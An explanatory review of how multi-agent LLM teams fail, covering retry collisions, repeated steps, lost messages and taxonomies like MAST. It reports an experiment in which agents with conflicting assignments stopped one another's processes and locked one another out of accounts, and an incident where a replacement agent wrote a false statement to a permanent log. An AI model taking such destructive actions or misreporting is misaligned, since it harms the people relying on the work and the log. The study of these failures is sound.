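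Each agent had a reason to ask often, because a slower one might lose its place. The usual remedy is to wait longer after each refusal and to vary the delay at random. If 30 agents all retry after ten seconds, their requests collide again, but if each waits a random time of up to 30 seconds, an average of one request arrives per second. Ordinary software should pick the random delay, because copies of one model might well choose the same number. Job identifiers would also help, since the queue could keep one request per job and ignore repeats.

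Sometimes agents interfere with one another because their assignments conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's processes and locked one another out of accounts.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With a lease on the program, each agent would have known at the start that another was already working on it, but somebody would still have had to decide which language to use.

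### Repeated steps in older teams

MAST (Cemri and Pan, 2025), the catalogue of team failures that AgentRx drew on, gives a broader picture of early-2025 systems. Its latest version covers 1,642 logs from teams running on models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation. Repeating completed steps accounted for 15.7% of the failures, and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Missing or incomplete verification accounted for 8.2% and incorrect verification for 9.1%, so together they were slightly more common than repetition.

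The figure for ignored input may be low because of how these teams were built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace, which makes it hard for a message to get lost. The paper studies agents that keep private records and act for different people, and the failures it lists include a lead agent that stays silent and delegated work that nobody integrates.

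It also argues that repeated steps do not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong as a general rule, because an agent can repeat its own steps. CooperBench's agents kept sending the same messages even though they had separate contexts.

### What happens in deployed teams

The evidence on lost messages and agents that stop answering in deployed teams in 2026 consists of case reports. CooperBench measured unanswered questions, but its software delivered every message immediately. Mieczkowski and colleagues timed slow agents but left tolerance of crashed or unresponsive agents to future work.

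Evidence about agreement among agents also comes mostly from experiments. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies how discussions go wrong, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and it calls for validation in deployed systems. The LATTE paper, by Mieczkowski and colleagues, cites *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) as evidence that self-organising teams can't overcome individual members' failures.

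*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including some in which agents retried without limit. The catalogue shows that such failures occur, but not how often, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

*Seven parallel-wake races in a shared-checkout multi-agent system*, a developer's account, describes two agents, Claude and Codex, that share a copy of the code, an email outbox and a digital wallet. They sometimes start within seconds of each other, and no scheduler decides which one acts, so they coordinate afterwards through messages and logs. The post lists seven incidents in which both agents had done real work and reported it truthfully. A team can merge two versions of a file later but can't recall an email that both agents have sent.

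Another developer, Hug-zol, avoids simultaneous work by making the agents take turns. Claude Code writes, GPT-5.5 reviews, and they exchange messages through a shared folder. In zolcal's *debate*, the published version of this system, no agent may post out of turn, so an agent can't send the same report twice in a row. But if the agent whose turn it is has crashed, the other can't proceed, so a small program regularly checks the folder and wakes whichever agent should go next.

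One night at 02:00, that program judged a participant too slow and started an agent in its place. The replacement did the work correctly in 34 seconds, but it also wrote a false statement to the permanent log. Later sessions that rely on the log could repeat the statement as fact.

One incident can't show how often such replacements go wrong. A developer could measure this by deliberately stopping agents and delaying messages, then counting the tasks that the team loses or does twice.
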